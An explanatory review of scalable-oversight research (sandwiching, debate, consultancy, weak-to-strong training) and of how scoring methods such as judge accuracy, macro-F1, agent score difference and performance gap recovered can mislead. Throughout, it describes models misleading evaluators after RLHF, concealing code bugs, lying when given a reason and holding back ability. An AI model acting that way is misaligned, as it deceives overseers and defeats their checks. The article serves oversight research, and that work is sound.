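# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong experiments scored by task accuracy: what the numbers measure

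## The problem of supervising a model that knows more than its judge

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers test supervision procedures mostly on questions whose answers they already know. They score a procedure by how often the supervisor ended up right, or by how much of the stronger model's ability the supervision elicited. What such a score measures depends a good deal on why the stronger model might give a wrong answer.

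These procedures are needed because of how developers train language models. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually shape its behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate samples of the model's output, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce output that the reward model scores highly. The training signal is a prediction of what people will approve of, which matches correctness only as far as people can recognise it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call RLHF very effective where evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. They give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code as a case where evaluators cannot. Nobody reading that code could say with confidence whether it does what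 the user asked or is safe to run.

Ratings from people who cannot tell whether an answer is correct do more harm than random noise would, because training pushes the model towards whatever mistakes the raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to mark the output right or wrong, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Nobody asked the models to mislead, but approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training while their correctness barely improved, and the evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The effect might be a different size under other conditions, because the time limits were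 tight and the automatic reward for programming was designed to imitate a hurried rater, checking only whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this worry from short programs to a harder task, the plan to have AI agents do safety research on their own successors. They argue that such research is full of judgements that people get systematically wrong, so a reviewer's approval does not show that a result is correct, and the errors that survive review will be the ones reviewers are worst at seeing. In most sciences a later experiment exposes the mistake, but in safety research it could go unnoticed until a dangerous system is released.

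### Sandwiching

An experiment on this problem needs a judge who cannot check the model's answers and someone else who can, so that researchers can find out whether the method worked. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested a way to have both, which she called sandwiching. She started from the example of GPT-3, a language model that had learned from a vast amount of text on symptoms and remedies but gave health advice something like a random internet user's. To study that gap, researchers would pick a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group would then try to get results from the model as good as the more capable group could. For instance, people who cannot code would try to train a coding model to the standard that expert engineers reach with their own feedback.

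Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design and tried a simplified version of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full design, the non-experts may use the model however they like but may take no help from experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. The simplified version replaced the experts with the answer keys of two existing multiple-choice tests. This left the three parts that most later experiments start from: a weak judge, a strong model, and a ground truth that the experimenters use only for scoring.

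One test was MMLU, a collection of exam questions, many on specialised subjects. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words; participants had five minutes, too little to read the whole story. Participants could chat with an AI assistant before choosing an answer.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
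| Model, best of 20 written-out lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On MMLU, the model did no better when asked directly than the people it was helping did alone, but people using the model scored 18 points higher than either. According to their notes, participants did this by asking about each answer option in a fresh conversation, asking for quotations they could look up in the story, and learning to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic. These strategies work well on an assistant that makes mistakes, but they would work less well on one that was trying to get a particular wrong answer accepted and could give consistent answers across conversations.

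The experiment was small, with four participants per task in the analysis and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant from each group for doing too well without help to count as a weak judge. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants didn't have to work out whether a method could be trusted. No real supervisor of a superior model would have those answers. Even so, when the group's combined answer on MMLU carried the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time. They add that the chat drew out only the knowledge that the model "will produce when directly asked".

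Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want a piece of software but can neither fully specify it nor check the result. An expert judges how close they came to getting what they wanted.

### Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game in which two strong models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements to a judge, who names a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge then only has to settle a point about passports instead of comparing every possible destination. The method depends on the claim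 that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as a question for experiments. Experimenters commonly assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one.

In consultancy, a single strong model argues without an opponent for an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the model before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF, since it deliberately produces the persuasive falsehoods that RLHF might produce by accident. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as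 the judge in a consultancy. One difference is that chatbots are not assigned the wrong answer half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for.

In weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, which it does with many errors. They then train a much larger model on those flawed labels and test it against the ground truth. A second copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, sets the strong ceiling. The result is how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that ceiling the weakly supervised model closes, expressed as a share. They expect this to work because a large model has already learned most tasks of interest in pretraining, so the labels only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Debate and consultancy use argument to try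 to improve the judge's verdict, whereas weak-to-strong training leaves the weak supervisor as it is and relies on the strong model to make fewer errors than the labels it was trained on.

### Questions with known answers

All of these experiments use tasks that somebody has already solved. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the superhuman tasks motivating their work will have no correct labels, and that they use such labels now for scientific purposes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) studies models that review code, partly because it is somewhat easier to tell whether a problem reported in code is real. Bowkis and colleagues want more tasks with known answers for the harder judgements that safety research involves. They suggest questions that experts can judge but laypeople cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training data ends.

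When researchers know the correct answers, they can express how well supervision worked as a percentage. They can compare two methods on the same questions, count the cases in which a judge was confident and wrong, or trace an error back to the argument that caused it. They can also deliberately withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story but showed the judge only the passages the debaters chose to quote, so only the judge was in doubt about the answer.

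The judge's accuracy doesn't measure how the judge came to be right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a hypothetical procedure in which the strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. They tested which side Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose on school mathematics problems, and it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything would therefore have scored above 90% without any oversight taking place.

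### One wrong label, two causes

Suppose a strong model reviews a program that has a bug before release, and a judge must record whether the program contains one. The model has information about the bug that it would use in some other setting, but the judge records "no bug".

A cooperative model, one that tries to answer correctly once it understands the task, may still fail to report what it knows because nobody asked in the right way. Perhaps it was asked for a summary, or the conversation looked like a casual review in which nobody reports anything, and the model continued in the same manner. Something similar happened with the early coding model Codex. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex wrote buggier code after prompts containing subtle bugs than after clean ones, although the buggy prompts included an instruction to write correct code. Its performance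 on the clean prompts suggested that it could do better. The report says that the buggy prompts may simply have confused the model, but that this is unlikely to be a large factor. Measurements in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) suggested a similar gap, in which even large models know of flaws in an answer that they do not mention when asked for a critique. The remedy in such cases is elicitation, which means anything that gets a model to use knowledge it already has, such as a better question, a few worked examples, further training, or possibly even training on imperfect labels.

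In the other version, the model is misaligned. It conceals the bug by saying the program is fine, because the bug would serve some aim it has. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes test models trained to act this way, which scan code for vulnerabilities and withhold the ones that are hard to find. Such a model can give the same false answer to a clearer question. Training it on a weak supervisor's labels might teach it which bugs the supervisor can see. Measures that don't depend on the model's willingness to help are more promising, such as a rival model that gains by exposing the bug, a test the judge can run, or a method of reading the model's internal state.

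*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why good behaviour on checkable programs may not tell the two models apart. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and could tamper with the camera that people use to watch it. Its developers train it to answer questions about the diamond, using only cases simple enough for people to know the truth. A policy of reporting what the system knows would fit that training perfectly, but so would a policy of reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two policies give different answers only when the camera is wrong. The second policy needs no hostile aim, so the two versions of the bug story are the ends of a range, and a model that has merely learned to match its judge falls between them.

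Some researchers would call the model misaligned in both versions. Bowman and colleagues apply the word to any system that can do a task but does it badly when simply asked. Researchers disagree about whether elicitation counts as alignment, but the remedies for the two versions differ however the word is used.

A score in these experiments could reflect what the strong model knows, whether it says what it knows, or whether the judge would notice if it did not. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the first two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then gave it a reason to lie and compared the answers. A model was accurate if its beliefs matched the facts and honest if its statements matched its beliefs. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87),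 while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A high rate of correct answers to neutral questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will say what it believes when it has a reason to lie.

The method takes the neutral answer as the belief, so a model that knew about the bug but denied it every time would pass as honestly ignorant. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by looking for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and reports success on models not trained to evade the test. Even an honest answer can be wrong, though. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a football referee honestly passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call.

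Testing whether a judge would notice false claims requires a strong model that makes them. Consultancy and debate provide one by assigning a model to argue for a wrong answer, which is their great advantage over an experiment in which the model just tries its best. But a model that hides a bug on instruction is in that respect still cooperative, and its lies may be easier or harder to catch than those of a model that deceives without being told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, assume that current models can imitate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well".

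## How the scores are calculated and what they leave out

Most debate and consultancy experiments report judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. For example, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weak language models choose between two answers after reading a stronger model's arguments, then marked each choice against the answer key (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). With two options, guessing scores 50%. If the judge gives a probability instead of a choice, anything above 0.5 for the correct answer counts as right, so 51% scores the same as 100%.

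Two judges can have the same accuracy even if one is unsure about the questions they miss and the other is confident in every wrong answer. That difference matters to a supervisor. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran. Judges eventually reached about 84% accuracy, but they confidently settled on the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman would accept a judge who leaves many questions open, as long as the judge settles the rest correctly.

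### Honest and deceptive cases

Judge accuracy is also an average over two kinds of question: those on which the strong model argued for the truth and those on which it argued for something false. Let q be the share of questions on which it argued for the truth, a(honest) the judge's accuracy on those questions, and a(deceptive) the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

judge accuracy = q · a(honest) + (1 − q) · a(deceptive)

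Suppose the strong model argues for the truth on 90% of questions, and the judge is right on 95% of those questions and 30% of the others. Judge accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, which looks like effective supervision. If the same judge faces a model that always argues for the false answer, accuracy falls to 0.3, which is worse than guessing at random between two answers.

A more suspicious judge might be right 85% of the time whichever side the model takes. With the mostly truthful model, it scores 3.5 points lower than the trusting judge, but it scores higher once q falls below about 0.85. So a researcher who tests both judges on a truthful model and picks the higher scorer will pick the one that fails against a misaligned model.

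The label "deceptive" can cover a strong model that argues for a wrong answer because it is mistaken, because the experimenter assigned it that answer, or because it has some aim of its own. Most experiments cover only the first two cases. Kenton and colleagues found that when the model argued for the answer it would itself have picked, that answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. They rightly report judge accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong picks, but the figure for wrong picks measures accuracy against honest mistakes, and they suspect those questions were also harder than average. A misaligned model could choose to lie only where the judge is weakest, so an a(deceptive) measured on randomly assigned lies may also be too high.

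The same arithmetic applies when a judge marks finished work, so a lenient judge looks accurate as long as most of the work it sees is good. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It plots each judge by the share of successful attempts it accepts and the share of failed attempts it rejects. A large group of judges accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller group, which included GPT-5.2, caught more failures but rejected more successes. Accepting an unfinished task as finished accounted for two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors.

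### Macro-F1

One way to stop a lenient judge from scoring well is to count the rarer verdict as heavily as the common one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, do this with a score called macro-F1. In their experiments a strong model writes a program or solves a puzzle, and a weaker model labels the answer correct or incorrect. Each label gets its own F1 score:

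F1 = 2 × (answers that the judge rightly gave the label) ÷ (answers that the judge gave the label + answers that deserved it)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect".

If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 80%. That judge's F1 is 0.89 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. A second judge who accepts 68 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 80%, but the two F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.55, and macro-F1 is 0.71.

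Macro-F1 still treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse when the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In one of their tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judged a stronger Opus model's answers to abstract visual puzzles, with and without seeing a critic's opinion. The critic's opinion raised macro-F1 by 0.14 even though the judge accepted wrong answers 8.5 percentage points more often, because it also accepted correct answers 33.3 points more often. When a Qwen model judged answers to programming problems, macro-F1 rose by 0.185, almost entirely because the judge accepted wrong answers 35 points less often.

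The Opus figures are rough. There were only 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.04 to 0.24, and 8.5 points is probably about four puzzles. But the two gains are close in size, and only the Qwen judge got better at catching errors.

### Trusting judges and weak baselines

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a hypothetical procedure, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes everything. In the formula above, a(honest) is then 1 and a(deceptive) is 0, so judge accuracy equals q. They expect OpenTrust to beat any procedure in which a weak judge has to think, when current models are the strong side.

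A score therefore needs a baseline. The natural one is the same judge answering alone, which they call NaiveJudge. But if the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, a judge working alone has less information, and a gain over that baseline may only mean that the debaters passed on some of the text. This is the clearest case of what they call the weak-baseline problem. They think the problem is much more general, because there is no obvious way to correct for how much information or intelligence a procedure adds to the judge's own.

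Earlier experimenters dealt with this by comparing debate with consultancy, where the judge does hear from a strong model. But when the experimenter assigns the consultant's answer at random, q is 0.5. The trusting judge from the example above would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625, which is 12.5 points below a debate score of 0.75. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was truthful 90% of the time, the same judge would score 0.885, which is higher than the debate score, without being any better at spotting a false argument.

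On this view, if debate beats random consultancy, that shows only that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise say random consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. Elasky and colleagues instead compare debate with open consultancy, which is a harder test, but the result again depends on how truthful the strong model is.

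### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a score that does not need a value for q. The agent score difference (ASD) is how much more reward a strong model earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. They run each question twice, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. In each run the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge ends up giving to the answer the model argued for. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

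ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p(false) is its probability for the false answer after hearing the case for that one. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so ASD is log(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. A positive ASD means that a model scores higher when it argues for the true answer. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so ASD is 0.

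They also run the reasoning the other way and use ASD to predict q. They assume that a model argues for the truth more often the better it pays, with a parameter β for how weakly it responds to the incentive:

q = e^(ASD/β) ÷ (1 + e^(ASD/β))

At an ASD of 0.29, a model with β = 1 would argue for the truth 57% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 would do so about 95% of the time. Under OpenTrust, the predicted rate is 50% for any β above zero, because arguing for a lie scores the same as arguing for the truth. So if the strong model chose what to argue based only on its score, OpenTrust's accuracy would drop from over 90% to 50%.

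ASD and judge accuracy measure the same thing in debates where two copies of a model write their arguments at the same time. The judge sees a single transcript in which each answer has a defender, and it makes no difference which copy is under test. So p(false) is 1 − p(true), and ASD becomes log(p(true) ÷ (1 − p(true))). On any one question, ASD is positive exactly when the judge favours the correct answer, and it grows with the judge's confidence in that answer. Averages over many questions can still rank two procedures differently, because accuracy ignores confidence. The same formula applies to a judge working alone, which makes NaiveJudge a usable baseline. In consultancy, the two runs produce different transcripts, and a judge can score well on accuracy while rewarding the consultant almost as much for lying as for telling the truth.

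A high ASD does not mean that the judge is right. For example, a very suspicious judge might give the true answer a probability of only 0.4 after a good case for it, and the false answer 0.1 after its own case. This judge is wrong whenever the model is truthful, yet ASD is log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), about 1.39, the same as for a judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. That may be acceptable in training, where the reward shapes the model, but not for someone who needs a correct answer today.

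In practice they use the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which ranges from −2 to 2. The suspicious judge scores 0.6 and the other judge scores 1.2.

### A test on school mathematics

They tried the score on 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and it never had a calculator. The strong models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Besides debate, consultancy and the judge alone, they tested a procedure they call Propaganda, a simplified stand-in for RLHF in which the judge reads one argument for one side and cannot ask questions.

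| Procedure | ASD (Brier version) | Expected judge score (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

The expected judge score measures how close the judge's probabilities came to the truth, weighted by how often the model would argue for each side given the incentive. Debate did best on both measures, and neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters wrote simultaneously made a significant difference. But debate was only modestly better than giving the judge no help. Under the Brier formula, the lone judge's score corresponds to an average probability of about 81% for the correct answer, and the scores for simultaneous debates correspond to about 85% or 86%.

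Consultancy did far worse than the judge alone. By the same formula, the judge believed a truthful consultant only 14 to 18 percentage points more than a lying one. Consultancy differs from Propaganda in letting the judge ask questions, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the questioning left the judge open to manipulation. But the prompts also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Only the consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

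The calculator probably mattered less than the design suggests, because it does little to settle an argument about a conceptual mistake, such as subtracting the wrong quantity. The prompt for the wrong answers called for mistakes of this kind because the strong models would have calculators.

They also tested whether ASD rises as the strong model gets better at earning reward. It rose in debate and in Propaganda, while consultancy showed no clear trend. If the rise continued in much more capable models, it would be encouraging for debate, but it is based on five combinations of model and tool, and they say it guarantees nothing about superhuman systems. They describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

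ASD still depends on how well current models simulate dishonesty, because p(false) comes from a model told to argue for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues note that the models in their experiments were trained to be honest, which may make them worse at arguing for a falsehood. If so, p(false) is too low and ASD is too high.

The published ASD figures are also averages. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want later work to look at the worst cases, because a single undetected piece of vulnerable code could cause a catastrophe. For example, an ASD of 1.5 on 95 questions and −1.5 on the other five gives an average of 1.35, but a model that could recognise those five would gain by lying on them.

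### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training involves no arguments and no verdict, so its score compares three models instead. Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR), and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the formula unchanged:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and each term in performance gap recovered (PGR) is a test score, usually accuracy. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 80, the student has closed 15 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.75. The research group EleutherAI notes that a student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would get 0. A student therefore raises its PGR by departing from its labels where they are wrong.

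PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. If the weak supervisor scores 78, the student 79 and the ceiling 80, PGR is 0.5, and one point of noise in the student's score moves it to either 0 or 1. With a 20-point gap, the same noise would move PGR by only 0.05. In one result from *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 becomes a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, which implies a gap of about 21 points. With a two-point gap, the same uncertainty in accuracy would make the uncertainty in PGR ± 0.45.

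The ceiling is only the score of one training run, and a student can beat it. In a maths experiment from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. Ordinary weak-to-strong training reached 16.8%, a PGR of 66%. Filtering the training data raised the student's score to 21.2%, a PGR of 120%. Another student in the experiment matched the ceiling, for a PGR of 100%, but still got about 80% of the problems wrong.

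The weak model sometimes scores higher than the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reported a weak model at 0.894 and a ceiling of 0.891, and treated PGR as invalid in that case. The formula would have given a PGR of 4.7 to a student that scored 0.88, which is worse than both. EleutherAI left out four of 25 datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them, and cut some extremely low values from one graph. These decisions are sensible, but a mean PGR can depend heavily on them. Burns and colleagues report medians across their language tasks, which reduces the effect of extreme values.

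The known answers can also leak into the method. Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the moment of highest true accuracy, rather than training to the end, would have added 15 percentage points to PGR on language tasks. They call this cheating because nobody supervising a superhuman model could do it. They checked results against the ground truth many times while developing their methods, but kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of that process. When they added a training step that also helped models trained on correct labels, they recalculated the ceiling with the same step, because the old ceiling would have made the student's PGR too high.

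Some researchers report other quantities alongside PGR or in place of it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) gives the distance to the ceiling in percentage points, for reward models trained on one set of preference data and tested on another. On familiar data, the best method beat the ceiling by 0.11 points. On unfamiliar data, it fell 5.45 points short, and only 0.23 of those points came from the weak labels. The rest would have appeared even with correct labels for the original data. A PGR measured only on familiar data would not have shown this shortfall. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison with a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels available. If that model makes fewer errors than the weakly supervised one, the weak labels were not worth using, even if PGR is well above zero.

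Burns and colleagues intend the ceiling to represent the strong model's full ability at the task. This also assumes that training on correct labels brings out that ability, as it should with a cooperative model. But if a model able to score 95 holds back, scoring 80 when trained on correct labels and 75 when trained on weak ones, then with a weak supervisor at 60, PGR is still 0.75, because the formula uses 80 as the ceiling.

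## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

Much of the early testing of debate used QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, had contributors read a whole passage, usually a science-fiction story, before writing questions about it. People working against the clock could answer only about half of these questions. An experimenter can therefore make the debaters much better informed than the judge simply by hiding the story from the judge. The version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) works like this:

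1. The experimenters pick a question that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most hurried readers got wrong. They keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.
2. They give the story to two debaters and assign one answer to each. The judge sees the question and both answers.
3. The debaters argue for three rounds, writing up to 150 words each per round. They write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other until the next round.
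4. The debaters put tags around anything they quote from the story. A program compares each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks it as verified or unverified. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only the verified ones.
5. The judge picks an answer, and the experimenters compare it with the ground truth.

The design depends on the quotation check. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

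### The first results

The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate, though their judges had brief access to the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and choose short supporting excerpts. They gave 194 judges 90 seconds with the story. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the excerpts, and 71.7% when they also saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

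An earlier debate experiment may have failed to help judges because the writers had not seen each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

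In one example from that experiment, judges had to decide what mainly concerns an alien machine carrying human passengers. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One took this as a hint of bounty hunters, while the other objected that the story never mentions any. A quotation check would verify the line in both arguments, but it could not confirm the objection, because no quotation can show that something is missing from a story.

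Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from judges and used stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges in 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies. In another 87 debates and 76 consultancies, GPT-4 argued before human judges, and the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated quotations.

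In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote only an opening statement, because earlier models had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds. The debaters were trained with reinforcement learning to convince the judge, and the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67%, well above chance, which suggests that some answers were guessable.

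Khan and colleagues ran the largest of these early experiments. Their debaters were mostly versions of GPT-4-Turbo. In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate also beat consultancy when models judged a separate set of 400 questions.

| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
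| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Radhakrishnan, model debaters and judge | 67.0% | – | 77.7% | – |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters and judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Different baselines explain part of the change since 2022. The earlier judges could skim the story and were already right about 70% of the time, so a debate had less to add than it did for judges who had no other information. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did better with no access to the story than the earlier judges did with limited access. The questions, judges and debaters also differed, so it is hard to say what mattered most.

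### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens to the judge when debaters get better at winning. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, which is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

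1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, means winning about 64% of the time. Nothing in the calculation depends on which answer is correct.

The researchers created 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models, mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of an argument and another model, which has not read the story, picks the one most likely to convince the judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

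This was encouraging because a developer supervising a superhuman model would not have the correct answers but could still record who won each debate. If winning and telling the truth go together, training models to win would improve the judge's accuracy without anyone needing to know the correct answers. The result is also relevant to the fear that better arguers will be better liars. Khan and colleagues called it only weak evidence about what would happen if both debaters argued as well as possible.

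The choice of language model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else, so the trend is partly a comparison between weaker and stronger models. Scores on QuALITY also rise with general ability. Sampling more than 16 versions of an argument brought no further gain, so the experiment provides little evidence about much heavier optimisation. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, although the questions were different. But those two debaters produced very similar results even though their ratings were 139 points apart, which suggests that ratings based on model judges do not closely predict results with human judges. Radhakrishnan had found no strong relationship between a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy.

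### Quotations and arguments

To find out how much the quoted text mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with only quotations and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, apparently because free text gave the wrong side more room to persuade. Of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotations poorly. These findings are consistent with the 2022 result, in which excerpts helped and arguments did not.

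Judges' accuracy depends on which passages they see as well as how much of the text. Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in the debates, but judges were less accurate with consultants. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passage that disproves it, whereas an opponent in a debate has a strong reason to quote it. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them.

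The opponent could be helping the judge in two ways, by bringing different evidence or by rebutting false claims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates these using "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker has seen the other's case. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Khan and colleagues' model judges were also most accurate after one or two rounds, before the debaters had much chance to answer each other. So most of the benefit seems to come from seeing evidence chosen by both sides, and less from rebuttal, although the original argument for debate depends on lies being easy to refute.

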